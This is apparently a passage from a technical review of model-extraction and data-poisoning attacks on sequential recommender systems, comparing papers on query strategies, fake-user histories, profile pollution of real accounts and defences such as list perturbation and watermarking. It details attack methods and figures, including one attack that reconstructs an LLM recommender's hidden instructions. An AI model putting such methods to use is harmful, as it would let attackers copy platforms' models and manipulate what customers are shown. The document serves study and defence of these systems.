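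With both methods, the attacker records the list that the victim returns after each click and uses it as the label for the history that produced it. Each label ranks 100 items, whereas an ordinary training example has one correct answer, so the attacker's data contain more information per click than the platform's own.

This explains why random queries work. The list returned for a random history shows which items the victim model associates with the last click, even though the history doesn't resemble a real shopper's.

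### The ranking loss

The surrogate has to learn from ranks alone. Let $s_1, \dots, s_k$ be the surrogate's scores for the items in the victim's list, in the victim's order, and let $n_1, \dots, n_k$ be its scores for k items drawn at random from the catalogue. The loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\max(0,\; s_{i+1} - s_i + \lambda_1) \;+\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\; n_i - s_i + \lambda_2)$$

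The first part penalises the surrogate unless each item in the list outscores the next one by at least $\lambda_1$. The second part penalises it unless each listed item outscores a random item by at least $\lambda_2$.

Suppose the victim returns three items and the surrogate scores them 2.0, 2.3 and 1.0. The random items score 0.5, 1.9 and 0.2. The margins are 0.5 and 1.0, as Yue and colleagues used for Steam.

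| Comparison | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd in the list | 2.3 − 2.0 + 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2nd and 3rd in the list | 1.0 − 2.3 + 0.5 = −0.8 | 0 |
| 1st and a random item | 0.5 − 2.0 + 1.0 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 2nd and a random item | 1.9 − 2.3 + 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3rd and a random item | 0.2 − 1.0 + 1.0 | 0.2 |

The first part is 0.8 / 2 = 0.40 and the second is 0.8 / 3 = 0.27, so the loss is 0.67. A training step would raise the scores of the first and third items and slightly lower the score of the second, which the surrogate has wrongly placed first. It would also lower the scores of the last two random items.

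This loss has some weaknesses. It compares each random item with only one listed item, so it doesn't penalize the random item with a score of 1.9 for outranking the third listed item. Other random draws should eventually penalize such errors. The loss also treats all neighbouring pairs alike, so swapping items 99 and 100 adds as much to the loss as swapping the first two, although hardly anyone will look at the bottom of the list. And with 100 items and a margin of 0.5, the loss reaches zero only if the first item outscores the last by at least 49.5. The attacker has to impose some spacing because the victim's lists don't show the real spacing.

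### What 5,000 sequences achieved

Yue and colleagues copied NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M, Steam and Beauty, using 5,000 sequences per copy and a surrogate of the same type as the victim. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, Agreement@10 was 0.574 for autoregressive queries and 0.452 for random ones. Copies made with autoregressive queries thus shared almost six of their top ten items with the victim on average, though not necessarily in the same order.

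The copies looked even better when judged by accuracy, with an average hit rate on real users' next items about 95% of the victim's, but accuracy is a poor test of copying. On Steam, a NARM surrogate trained on random queries had an HR@10 of 0.849 against the victim's 0.848, yet the two models shared only 64% of their top ten items. Two quite different models can both score well when the true next item is ranked against only 100 random negatives.

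The copies of the Beauty recommenders were much worse. Autoregressive queries gave an average agreement of 0.67 on MovieLens and 0.70 on Steam, but only 0.36 on Beauty. For NARM on Beauty, autoregressive queries did worse than random ones, with an agreement of 0.425 against 0.511. For BERT4Rec on Beauty, random queries gave an agreement of only 0.043.

One likely reason is the size of the catalogue. On MovieLens, 5,000 sequences of 200 items could include each of the 3,416 films almost 300 times. On Beauty, where sequences have 50 items, the same number of sequences could include each of the 54,542 products fewer than five times. Autoregressive queries also cover the catalogue unevenly, because they repeatedly include the products the victim tends to recommend.

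Yue and colleagues blame sparse data. They filtered Beauty to keep only users and items with at least five actions, then six, seven and eight. As the minimum rose from five to eight, agreement rose from 0.651 to 0.791 for SASRec and from 0.561 to 0.717 for BERT4Rec. But this filtering also shrinks the catalogue, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sparsity from that of catalogue size.

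An attacker may not know what type of model the platform runs. When Yue and colleagues tried every pairing of surrogate and victim, NARM surrogates had the highest average agreement with the victims, at 0.597, compared with 0.548 for SASRec and 0.471 for BERT4Rec. More queries improved the copies quickly at first and then only marginally.

### How many queries is that?

Yue and colleagues count each sequence as one query, but the attacker collects a list after every click, so a budget of 5,000 queries is larger than it sounds. On MovieLens, 5,000 sequences of 200 items produce about a million lists, roughly the number of choices made by all 6,040 real users in the dataset. On Steam and Beauty, the attacker needs about 250,000 lists.

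If the platform offers an API that accepts any history, a script can collect these lists fairly quickly. On an ordinary website, the attacker has to build each history by clicking, starting each time with no earlier activity on record. With a session-based recommender, clearing the cookies may be enough to reset the history. A recommender that uses long histories would require 5,000 new accounts, while the poisoning takes 60 on MovieLens. The platform might also train on the attacker's queries, which would then make up almost half of the histories in its data.

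Other researchers consider this unrealistic. In their 2025 work on a dual-promotion attack, Zhao and colleagues call intensive querying of the victim at scale impractical, and they instead train their surrogate on public histories. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) also treats extensive querying as infeasible. It presents PUDA, an attack on recommenders built from large language models. PUDA trains its surrogate on a limited set of observed interactions and on synthetic data. It also tries to reconstruct the hidden instructions that the victim's language model follows.

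Yue and colleagues argue that autoregressive queries are hard to detect because they resemble normal behaviour. That may be true of the items in a sequence, but it's less convincing for the traffic as a whole, since the average Beauty customer has about nine actions and each of the attacker's 5,000 customers would have 50.

### Reaching items the victim rarely recommends

Later attacks mostly try to improve the queries. An autoregressive attacker sees only the items the victim recommends, and soon runs out of new ones. Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM4MEA* that after about 50 rounds on the Beauty dataset, the victim's lists contained almost no items it hadn't already recommended.

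*Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Liu, 2024) lets the attacker start with up to 10% of the real histories, which are used only indirectly to train the surrogate. A small attention network learns from them which recommended items a real user is likely to choose, and a second component learns when users ignore the recommendations. The attack then builds its own sequences, choosing some items from the victim's list and drawing others at random from the whole catalogue.

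With 5,000 synthetic sequences, this raised the average agreement on Beauty from 0.35 with plain autoregressive queries to 0.51. The gains on MovieLens and Steam were only about 0.03. The attacker doesn't need many real histories. For NARM on Beauty, agreement was 0.618 with 1% of the data and 0.648 with 10%.

The random items may have helped more than the carefully chosen ones. On the Beauty dataset, the network that picks from the list scored 0.53 to 0.56 on what Zhang and Liu label "Auc". If this is the usual AUC, random guessing would score 0.5. The component that decides when to leave the list scored 0.70 to 0.81.

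The attack also seems to need more queries than its stated budget. Its training procedure sorts the real histories by whether the user's next item appeared in the victim's list, so the attacker has to obtain the victim's lists for those histories too. Zhang and Liu mention only synthetic data when they define a query. On Steam, using 10% of the users would add about 33,000 real histories to the 5,000 synthetic ones.

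LLM4MEA replaces the random draw with a simulated shopper. It assumes that the attacker knows the type of model and can see every item's title and category, but has no real histories. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, chooses what to click from the victim's list, given the first and last few items in the history so far and a summary of the shopper's tastes. Zhao, Jing and colleagues shuffle the list first because GPT-4o-mini otherwise made 70% of its choices from the first 30 of 100 places. Attacking NARM on Beauty cost $7.69 when the shopper chose five items at a time and about $38 when it chose one.

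LLM4MEA also adds purely random sequences, enough to cover an expected 90% of the catalogue. Covering 90% of N items takes about N × ln 10, or 2.3N, random draws, which is about 126,000 for Beauty. If each sequence has 50 items, as in 2021, about 2,500 of the 5,000 sequences are random.

These random sequences provide about three quarters of LLM4MEA's improvement over plain autoregressive queries. Averaged over NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec on Beauty, Steam and a dataset of video game reviews, the results for Agreement@10 were:

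| Queries | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, drawn at random from the list | 0.565 |
| Language model's choices, without random sequences | 0.595 |
| Random only | 0.627 |
| Full LLM4MEA, with random sequences | 0.697 |

The language model by itself adds only about 0.03. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a mixture of random and plain autoregressive sequences, which might do nearly as well without a language model. It also isn't clear that the simulated shopper puts items in a much more realistic order. Compared with plain autoregressive queries, LLM4MEA reduced divergence from the real histories by 65% for single items but by less than 5% for pairs of neighbouring items.

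This makes the attack harder to hide. With a large catalogue, random sequences help most, and a visitor who clicks on 50 unrelated products looks much less like a customer than one who follows the recommendations.

### Choosing more informative queries

In *Sim4Rec*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) aim to make a good copy of the victim recommender from only 1,000 sequences, because an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed can't query it too often. The attacker has no training data and doesn't need to know the victim's architecture.

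Sim4Rec starts with autoregressive queries but changes the odds of choosing each item in the victim's list. An item that has appeared f times in the synthetic data gets a weight of 1/(f + 1) while f is below three, and a different discount after that. The attack halves the weight if the item is already in the current sequence. For example, a listed item that has appeared twice, including once in the current sequence, has a weight of 1/6, compared with 1 for an item that has never appeared.

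A small recurrent network, the *generator*, then learns to imitate the resulting sequences. Next, the generator and the surrogate train against each other. The generator receives a reward when the surrogate's ranked list for a sequence differs from the victim's, which focuses the attacker's queries on sequences the surrogate still gets wrong. The surrogate then trains on those sequences to match the victim.

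When the surrogate was the same type of model as the victim, agreement between the two, averaged over NARM and SASRec, was 0.72 on MovieLens, 0.64 on Steam and 0.32 on Beauty. Plain autoregressive queries with the same budget gave 0.60, 0.56 and 0.24. SASRec on MovieLens improved most, from 0.502 to 0.723.

These experiments also weaken the case for using NARM to copy every victim model. With 1,000 autoregressive sequences on MovieLens, a NARM surrogate reached an agreement of 0.354 with a SASRec victim, while a SASRec surrogate reached 0.502. Sim4Rec raised the NARM surrogate's agreement to 0.644.

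Removing the first stage, which produces varied, realistic sequences, lowered agreement by an average of 0.147, compared with 0.065 for removing the adversarial training, which searches for disagreements. Removing the two penalties on repeated items lowered it by 0.066 and 0.049, respectively.

The query budget is hard to interpret here too. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they divide the 1,000 queries between the two stages. They also train on a pool of 12,800 sequences (100 batches of 128), which 1,000 queries can't fill without repeats. If the attack queried the victim about every new sequence during a long training run, it would use far more than 1,000 queries.

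### Learning more from each list

An attacker can also keep the queries the same and change how the surrogate learns from the victim's ranked lists. Sim4Rec replaces the pairwise loss with a listwise one. This loss models a ranking as items drawn one at a time without replacement, with chances proportional to the exponential of the surrogate's scores. It equals the negative logarithm of the probability of drawing the victim's list in the right order before any random item.

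For the scores in the earlier example, the probabilities of the three correct draws are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.22. Their product is about 0.025, which gives a loss of 3.7. The third probability is low partly because of the random item that scores 1.9. The pairwise loss didn't compare that item with the third listed item.

Zhang and Liu add a correction for items that the surrogate ranks too high or too low. The correction made little difference in most cases. For NARM on MovieLens, for example, the best setting raised agreement from 0.749 to 0.752. The largest gain was for BERT4Rec on Beauty, where adding the correction to plain autoregressive queries raised agreement from 0.285 to 0.341.

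Model extraction has uses other than poisoning. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) describes ME-MIA, which copies a sequential recommender to find out whether a particular user's history was in its training data. ME-MIA trains the copy to match both the items in the recommender's list and their order.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, compare their own extraction method with ME-MIA and the 2021 attack. They are a different group from the creators of LOKI. Their attacker receives only ranked lists, without the victim's weights or training data, and makes autoregressive queries. The new part is a loss that gives more weight to the top of the list. The item in place j gets the value $v_j = 0.97^{\,j-1}$, and a softmax turns these values into target probabilities:

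$$p_j = \frac{\exp(v_j/0.5)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp(v_i/0.5)}$$

The surrogate learns to match these probabilities while also minimising the pairwise loss from 2021.

Zhang, Li and colleagues justify the formula with psychological research on how people's attention declines as they read down a list. But the victim is a neural network, and the order of its list doesn't show how quickly its scores fall. The chosen settings also produce a gentle decline, so that in a list of 100, the first item gets about 3.3% of the total weight, the tenth 2.1% and the last 0.5%. Agreement improved as they raised the decay factor from 0.7 to 0.97, which spreads the extra weight over more of the list. The formula may help mainly by providing a smoother training signal.

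The average agreement was 0.70 on MovieLens, 0.76 on Steam and 0.42 on Beauty. On Beauty, the improvement over the 2021 attack was 23% for NARM, 6% for BERT4Rec and 2% for SASRec. Zhang, Li and colleagues highlight the NARM result.

### Can the results be compared?

The table gives each attack's average Agreement@10 when the surrogate and the victim have the same architecture. The figures in parentheses are for the plain autoregressive attack, as reported in the same paper.

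| Attack | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, 2021 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Zhang and Liu, up to 10% of real data | 0.70 (0.67) | 0.72 (0.69) | 0.51 (0.35) |
| Wang and colleagues, Sim4Rec, 1,000 sequences | 0.72 (0.60) | 0.64 (0.56) | 0.32 (0.24) |
| Zhao and colleagues, LLM4MEA | not tested | 0.78 (0.75) | 0.68 (0.39) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 0.70 (0.66) | 0.76 (0.68) | 0.42 (0.38) |

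These results are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues leave out BERT4Rec, which is often the hardest of the three models to copy, and use a smaller budget. Even results that should match can differ widely. For random queries to BERT4Rec on Beauty, Yue and colleagues found an agreement of 0.043, while the later LLM4MEA experiments produced 0.701, although both used the same number of users and items and 5,000 sequences. In the LLM4MEA experiments, random queries outperformed LLM4MEA itself for BERT4Rec on Beauty and on the video game reviews.

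In the 2026 comparison, Zhang, Li and colleagues seem to have copied several results for the 2021 attack from the original paper instead of rerunning the attack on their own victims. Those results match the original to three decimal places on every measure, even though the victims' accuracy scores differ slightly. For BERT4Rec on Steam, three of the four figures match, but Agreement@10 is 0.607 instead of 0.667. If that is a typing error, it raises the apparent improvement in this case from about 0.05 to 0.11.

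On MovieLens and Steam, the simple attack from 2021 produces fairly close copies, and later methods improve on it modestly at the same budget. The gains are bigger on Beauty, where better coverage of the catalogue seems to matter most. In all these experiments, the researchers copied models they had trained themselves on public data, and they didn't test the methods on a live shop.

### Protecting the lists

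A platform can make copying harder by returning shorter lists. Zhao, Jing and colleagues found that agreement increased as they lengthened the lists from 10 to 200 items. Few customers read 100 recommendations, so a shorter list does the platform little harm. Copying is still possible with shorter lists, since Zhang and Liu's attack worked with lists of 50.

A platform can also defend itself by changing the lists. *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2023) introduced Gradient-based Ranking Optimization, which it describes as the first defence of this kind. The platform trains its own imitation of the recommender, finds which swaps in the lists would most increase the imitation's loss, and trains the real recommender to produce similarly altered rankings. The paper reports that this made copies less useful while the recommender remained useful.

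Zhao, Jing and colleagues tried a simpler defence, replacing 10% of each list with random items, again using NARM on Beauty. Agreement fell from 0.639 to 0.448 for LLM4MEA and from 0.626 to 0.356 for random queries. It didn't fall for plain autoregressive queries, which had reached only 0.32 without the defence.

They describe the effect on recommendations as slight but give no figure for it. If the replacements are spread evenly, a customer would see on average one irrelevant item in every ten. An attacker could also repeat each query and discard the items that don't reappear, unless the platform always returns the same altered list for a given history.

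Platforms can instead try to prove that someone has copied their model. They can watermark it by training it to give unusual responses to certain inputs, then look for the same responses in a suspected copy. According to *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026), such memorised watermarks may disappear during copying because they have little to do with the model's normal recommendations. Even a watermark that survives wouldn't do much against poisoning, since the attacker can keep the surrogate private.

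### Does a closer copy make poisoning more effective?

Most of this research measures how well a surrogate imitates its victim, but a poisoner needs the surrogate to predict whether fake histories will change the victim's weights as intended when it retrains. Two models can return similar lists before retraining and still respond differently to the same new data, and Agreement@10 doesn't measure that difference.

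Yue and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and the PUDA paper go on to poison a victim after extracting a copy. PUDA's attack also rewrites the target item's description. Zhang and Liu stop at extraction, as does the LLM4MEA paper. Zhang, Li and colleagues report only profile pollution, though they sometimes call it poisoning. Their method also chooses items using a table of item co-occurrences in historical logs, which is hard to reconcile with an attacker who has no training data.

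The papers that test poisoning disagree about how much the quality of the copy matters. Yue and colleagues got similar results when they designed fake histories using the victim itself instead of a copy. They concluded that the method for building the sequences might be limiting the attack more than the copy was. Wang and colleagues found that closer copies made poisoning more effective. They replaced the original surrogates in LOKI and a gradient-based attack with extracted ones, and measured how often the target item reached SASRec's top ten.

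Both findings could be right if a very poor copy misleads the attacker but a moderately good one is enough for the attack. The SASRec copies that Wang and colleagues compared on MovieLens had agreement ranging from 0.33 to 0.72, so some were poor.

LOKI performed about as well with Sim4Rec's copy as with its original surrogate, which was trained on real data. At least in this experiment, the attacker could replace the private activity log with queries. Yue and colleagues had considered LOKI infeasible to run against a transformer because of the Hessian. Wang and colleagues ran it against one, but they don't explain how they handled that computation.

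## Poisoning recurrent and transformer recommenders with a copied model, 2021

Yue and colleagues used their copy of the victim recommender to write histories for fake users. Each fake user alternates between a target item and items that, according to the copy, are unlikely to lead to the target. The attacker hopes that the victim, once retrained on these histories, will recommend the target after almost any item.

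Yue and colleagues tested this on NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec with the MovieLens-1M, Steam and Beauty datasets, retraining each victim model on the poisoned data. These results are much more relevant to modern sequential recommenders than those of the 2020 LOKI experiments, because neither victim in LOKI was a neural network.

### Finding an item that doesn't fit

A fake history starts with the target item t. The attacker adds a random item as a placeholder, feeds both items to the copied model, and computes the loss for predicting t as the next item. The loss is high if the copied model gives t a low probability.

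The attacker owns the copy, so they can also compute the gradient g of this loss with respect to the placeholder's vector e. One step against the gradient gives a vector that should make t more likely:

$$e' = e - \epsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$$

Yue and colleagues set ε to 1. The catalogue probably has no item with the vector e′, so the attacker computes the cosine similarity between e′ and every item's vector. Items with a high similarity should lead to t, but the poisoning attack takes the ten items with the lowest similarity. It replaces the placeholder with one of the ten, chosen at random, adds t after it, and repeats this until the history is full.

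Suppose each vector has two numbers, the placeholder is at (0.4, −0.2) and the gradient is (0.3, −0.1). The signs are (1, −1), so e′ is (−0.6, 0.8). An item at (−0.5, 0.9) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with e′, and an item at (0.7, −0.6) has one of −0.98. The attack would favour the second item because, judging by the copy's gradient, that item makes t less likely.

The attack uses the copy only for this. LOKI tried to estimate how each fake click would change the victim's weights. This attack is instead based on the intuition that a model trained to predict t after irrelevant items will predict t more often in general.

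### Why choose unlikely items?

One possible reason is that a model learns more from surprising examples. Under cross-entropy, a training example pushes up the label's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the label. If the model gives t a probability of 0.5, the push is 0.5. If it gives t a probability close to 0, the push is close to 1.

But a random item would score almost as high on this measure. Beauty has 54,542 products, so the average product has a probability of about 0.00002, which already puts the push at 99.998% of its maximum. Choosing the least likely contexts can hardly increase it.

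Yue and colleagues nevertheless found that their sequences beat RandAlter, a baseline that alternates targets with random items. They say their method connects the targets with unlikely popular items. It's not clear why those items would be popular, since the attacker doesn't know how popular items are and the algorithm doesn't use popularity. Perhaps items far from the target help the attack reach customers whose tastes would otherwise keep the target out of their recommendations.

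They also tried a reinforcement learning attack, which did worse and sometimes lowered the targets' rankings. One explanation they give is that this attack included the targets less often. This suggests that much of the alternating attack's strength comes from repeating the targets.

### What a 50-item history teaches

A 50-item history that starts with a target contains 25 targets and 25 filler items. It produces 49 training pairs, each made up of a history and the item that follows it. The label is a target in 24 of them:

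| History so far | Label |
|---|---|
| t | filler |
| t, filler | **t** |
| t, filler, t | filler |
| t, filler, t, filler | **t** |

(The published algorithm actually overshoots, because it adds items two at a time to a history of one and stops at 51. If the victim keeps only the latest 50 items, the label is a target in 25 pairs.)

The other 25 pairs train the victim model to recommend filler items to people who have just clicked a target. This doesn't help the attacker, but probably does little harm to the attack, since the fillers vary.

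A bigger problem is that every history with a target as its label already contains a target. The victim could learn that people who have clicked on targets will click on them again, which wouldn't help the attacker reach real customers who have never seen a target. For the attack to work, the victim has to learn from the fillers instead. The last click before each target label is always a filler, and recent clicks tend to matter most, so the victim probably learns from both the fillers and the earlier targets.

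BERT4Rec can predict the fake data even more easily because it uses the items on both sides of a gap. It can learn that a gap between two fillers should contain a target, but this pattern doesn't help it predict what comes after the last item in a real history.

Yue and colleagues didn't report a control in which fake users click several fillers and then a target once, so it's unclear how much the alternating order itself contributes.

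### Twenty-five targets at once

The attack described so far promotes a single item, but in their experiments Yue and colleagues promoted 25 together. At each step, the attack picked one of the 25 at random. This avoided creating many near-identical fake users and let the researchers retrain each victim model once, then test all the targets.

The fake-user ratio was 1%. To measure the attack, the researchers ranked each target against 100 random items for every user and calculated NDCG@10. On Beauty, the average NDCG@10 over the three victim models rose from 0.066 to 0.240.

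They also split the targets by popularity. The head is the most popular 20% of items, the tail is the least popular 20%, and the middle is the rest. These are the results for Beauty:

| Targets | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.261 → 0.425 | 0.246 → 0.477 | 0.260 → 0.364 |
| Middle | 0.023 → 0.217 | 0.030 → 0.309 | 0.027 → 0.135 |
| Tail | 0.002 → 0.086 | 0.009 → 0.235 | 0.002 → 0.036 |

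SASRec was the easiest to poison and BERT4Rec the hardest. The same order held for middle targets on MovieLens, but on Steam, NARM gained slightly more than SASRec. The differences on both datasets were much smaller than on Beauty.

Averaged over all three datasets, the relative gains were 30.8% for head targets, over 300% for middle ones and over 1,000% for tail ones. Yue and colleagues conclude that poisoning helps less popular items more. In absolute terms, though, head targets gained the most (0.080), followed by middle targets (0.074) and tail targets (0.044). The relative gain for tail targets was large because they started at only 0.004 and rose to 0.048.

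The averages also depend heavily on Beauty. Without it, the average gain is about 14% for the head, 64% for the middle and 250% for the tail.

If a recommender ranked the 101 items at random, a target's expected NDCG@10 would be 0.045. On Steam, the attack raised middle targets from 0.011 to 0.020 and tail targets from 0.000 to 0.004. Both groups still scored below chance, so I wouldn't call the promotion successful, whatever the percentage increase.

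### Do long fake histories explain the result on Beauty?

Every dataset has one fake user for every 100 real users, but the fake users' share of the clicks can be very different. The table shows how many clicks they add if every fake history is as long as the models allow.

In the last two rows, the head, middle and tail scores have weights of 20%, 60% and 20%, which reproduces the paper's post-attack averages.

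| | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake users | 60 | 3,345 | 402 |
| Clicks per fake user | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Clicks per real user | 166 | 13 | 9 |
| Fake clicks compared with real ones | 1.2% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Times each target is a label in the fake data | 238 | 3,211 | 386 |
| Real appearances of the average item | 294 | 333 | 7 |
| NDCG@10 before poisoning | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
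| NDCG@10 after poisoning | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The attack works best by far on Beauty, which also has the largest share of fake clicks. Each target becomes a label 386 times in a dataset where the average product appears about seven times. Even if the fake users had only nine clicks each, every target would be a label about 64 times.

But volume can't be the whole explanation. Each Steam target would become a label over 3,000 times, almost ten times as often as the average game appears in the real data, yet the targets hardly moved. The MovieLens targets received a much smaller dose but gained slightly more.

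Perhaps the models trained on Steam learned to treat the fake users as a separate group whose past clicks on targets predict more clicks on targets. Training on hundreds of thousands of real histories might have kept the models from applying that pattern to anyone else. Another possible explanation is that the fake histories were shorter than 50 items. An experiment that varied their length while holding the number of fake clicks constant would distinguish between these explanations.

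### Why a better copy didn't help

Yue and colleagues suspected that the main limit on the attack was the design of the fake sequences, because sequences built using the copied model worked about as well as those built using the victim itself.

This makes sense because the attack only needs the copy to identify some items that are unlikely to lead to a target, and almost every item in a large catalogue qualifies. Two models can differ in most of their top ten recommendations and still both rank a particular nail file low for someone who has just bought shampoo.

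An attack that planned its sequences more carefully might depend much more on a good copy, as the Sim4Rec experiments later suggested. The copy's quality also clearly mattered for another attack in the same 2021 paper.

### Adding items to real histories

Yue and colleagues also tested profile pollution, in which the attacker adds items to real users' histories. The method is nearly the same as for poisoning, except that the attacker looks for items that do lead to the target. The attacker takes the ten items most similar to e′, tries each one in the copied model, and keeps the one that gives the target the highest score. Yue and colleagues added ten items to each history on MovieLens and two on Steam and Beauty.

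This attack was much stronger on two of the datasets. The averages below use the same weights as before:

| Dataset | Before | After poisoning | After profile pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Steam | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Beauty | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The comparison favours pollution, because the attacker chooses items for each user and promotes one target at a time, whereas the poisoning attack splits its effort between 25 targets. The pollution attack also changes the history of every user in the dataset, which on Beauty means breaking into 40,226 accounts, while poisoning requires registering 402.

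Poisoning still beat pollution for middle and tail targets on Beauty. For middle targets, it raised NARM's score to 0.217, compared with 0.106 for pollution. For tail targets, it raised the score to 0.086, while pollution left it at about zero. BERT4Rec showed the same pattern. A couple of extra clicks can't do much for a product that rarely appears in the training data, but retraining can change how the model represents that product.

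The quality of the copy mattered, as one would expect for an attack that needs to find the few items that lead to the target. On MovieLens, pollution designed with a copy of NARM was 94.8% as effective as pollution designed with the victim, but the figure was only 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on Beauty.

### Swapping one or two items

Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022) followed up with *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, in which they replaced items in real histories instead of adding new ones. They assumed full access to the victim's weights. The attack computes the gradient for every item in a history, picks the items with the largest gradients, and swaps them for items that should make the target more likely. Each substitute must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original, so that the change doesn't stand out.

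The attack could swap two items on MovieLens-1M and only one on Beauty. One swap on Beauty raised NARM's average NDCG@10 for the targets from 0.064 to 0.239. Popular targets were again the easiest to promote. On MovieLens-1M they gained 0.409, compared with 0.057 for the least popular third.

Yue and colleagues also trained recommenders to resist such changes. Their stronger defence, adversarial training, mixes each item's vector with those of other items in the way that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model on the result. For NARM on Beauty, this reduced the attack's gain from 0.175 to 0.092. The same training may not stop fake users, because it protects against altered inputs, whereas poisoning changes the model's weights.

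### Pollution that retrains the model

Two later attacks are called profile pollution, but they change real users' *training* histories and then retrain the recommender. This makes them poisoning attacks that use hijacked accounts instead of fake ones.

The first is INFAttack, which Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*. They add two items to the end of every user's training history on MovieLens-1M and one on the other datasets. They estimate the effect of each possible addition with an influence function, as LOKI did, but apply it to deep models. They add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian to make it invertible. For SASRec on Beauty, INFAttack raised the targets' average NDCG@10 from 0.069 to 0.320.

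This is less impressive than it sounds, because an attacker who can edit everyone's training history could add the target to the end of each one, making it the label after every real customer's clicks. None of the baselines does exactly this. The published selection rule also picks the item with the largest *absolute* influence, which could be an item that makes the target less likely to be recommended.

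The comparison with earlier attacks also has a problem. For several combinations of model and dataset, the baseline results match those in the 2022 paper to three decimal places, and that paper didn't retrain the victim models. For BERT4Rec, the figures for two of the datasets seem to be swapped. If Du and colleagues took these numbers from the earlier paper, they compared an attack that changes the model with attacks that only change its input.

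INFAttack also made the recommenders less accurate. BERT4Rec's HR@10 for the real next item on MovieLens-1M fell from 0.697 to 0.545, a drop that a platform would surely notice.

The second attack is CREAT, introduced in *Potent but Stealthy* (Su, Nan and colleagues, 2025). It replaces items in real histories with the target and uses reinforcement learning to choose which positions to change. One reward favours positions where the target differs most from the clicks before and after it, which is close to the 2021 idea of linking the target to irrelevant items. A second encourages variety, and a third penalises changes that make the history look unlike the original.

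CREAT raised the HR@10 of medium-popularity targets on Beauty from 0.003 to 0.150 for NARM and from zero to 0.260 for BERT4Rec. These scores look low next to the 2021 results, probably because Su and colleagues ranked the targets against a much larger set of items. The clean scores are far below what chance would give among 101 items.

Both papers compare their attacks with SimAlter and credit it to the 2021 paper, where SimAlter was a baseline that alternates targets with similar items. Neither tests the 2021 attack's alternating fake users, so their results don't show that changing real histories works better than that attack.

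More recent work on pollution has focused on making the added items look plausible. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued that gradients can select items unrelated to the target, such as a smart speaker to promote running headphones. Their method scores each candidate by a weighted sum of its gradient similarity and how often it appears with the target.

### Are fake accounts impractical?

Su and colleagues justify their approach by arguing that poisoning can be impractical because it needs large-scale access to user accounts or large numbers of fake profiles. This objection is reasonable for the Steam experiment, which has 3,345 fake users, but much weaker for MovieLens, where the attacker needs 60.

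Their own attack has the same problem. They assume that the attacker controls 10% of the training histories, and INFAttack needs all of these, which means controlling 604 real people's accounts on MovieLens-1M and about 2,236 on their version of Beauty. Changing one click per person may be hard to spot, but breaking into 604 accounts is surely harder than opening 60 new ones, unless the attacker already has malware on many devices.

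Fake users might also become more efficient. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) still uses a copied model to write fake histories, but surrounds the target with items that look more natural. Each history starts with a popular item and places the target among heavily recommended ones, while keeping the behaviour plausible.

*IndirectAD* (2025) directly reduces the number of fake accounts an attack needs. Its fake users promote the target through a *trigger item*, which links the target to the users the attacker wants to reach. In tests on four datasets and three recommenders, it increased the target's exposure with fake-user ratios as low as 0.05%. At that ratio, an attacker would need about 20 accounts for the Beauty data that Yue and colleagues used, and about 167 for their Steam data.

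## Poisoning the pre-training stage, 2023

NARM and SASRec learn only by predicting the next item, but some newer recommenders are first pre-trained on other tasks built from the same histories. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used fake users to poison this pre-training stage in *Poisoning Self-supervised Learning Based Sequential Recommendations*. The attacker does not know the victim model's architecture or weights and never queries the model. They report that a tiny number of fake users got the target item recommended to real users "more than thousands of times as before".

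That figure depends heavily on how rarely the recommender showed the target before the attack, though it sounds far more dramatic than anything from 2021.

### Practice tasks made from histories

Short histories give a recommender few next items to learn from. *Self-supervised learning* gets more out of them by turning each history into extra training tasks that need no outside labels. The model trains on these tasks first (*pre-training*), then starts from the resulting weights and learns to predict the next item (*fine-tuning*).

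One kind of training task is to predict hidden items in a sequence, as in BERT4Rec. S3-Rec, a 2020 recommender, includes this task in a separate pre-training stage before fine-tuning.

The other kind, *contrastive learning*, makes two altered copies of a history and trains the model to recognise that they come from the same one. CL4SRec (2022) makes its copies by cropping a history to a continuous stretch, masking some items, or shuffling a short stretch. It trains on the contrastive task and next-item prediction at the same time, so it has no separate pre-training stage.

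Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the vectors that the model produces for the two copies, and let $z_j$ stand for the copies of other users' histories in the same batch. A standard contrastive loss, called InfoNCE, is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_1, z_2)/\tau)}{\exp(\text{sim}(z_1, z_2)/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(z_1, z_j)/\tau)}$$

where sim measures how similar two vectors are and the *temperature* τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest ones.

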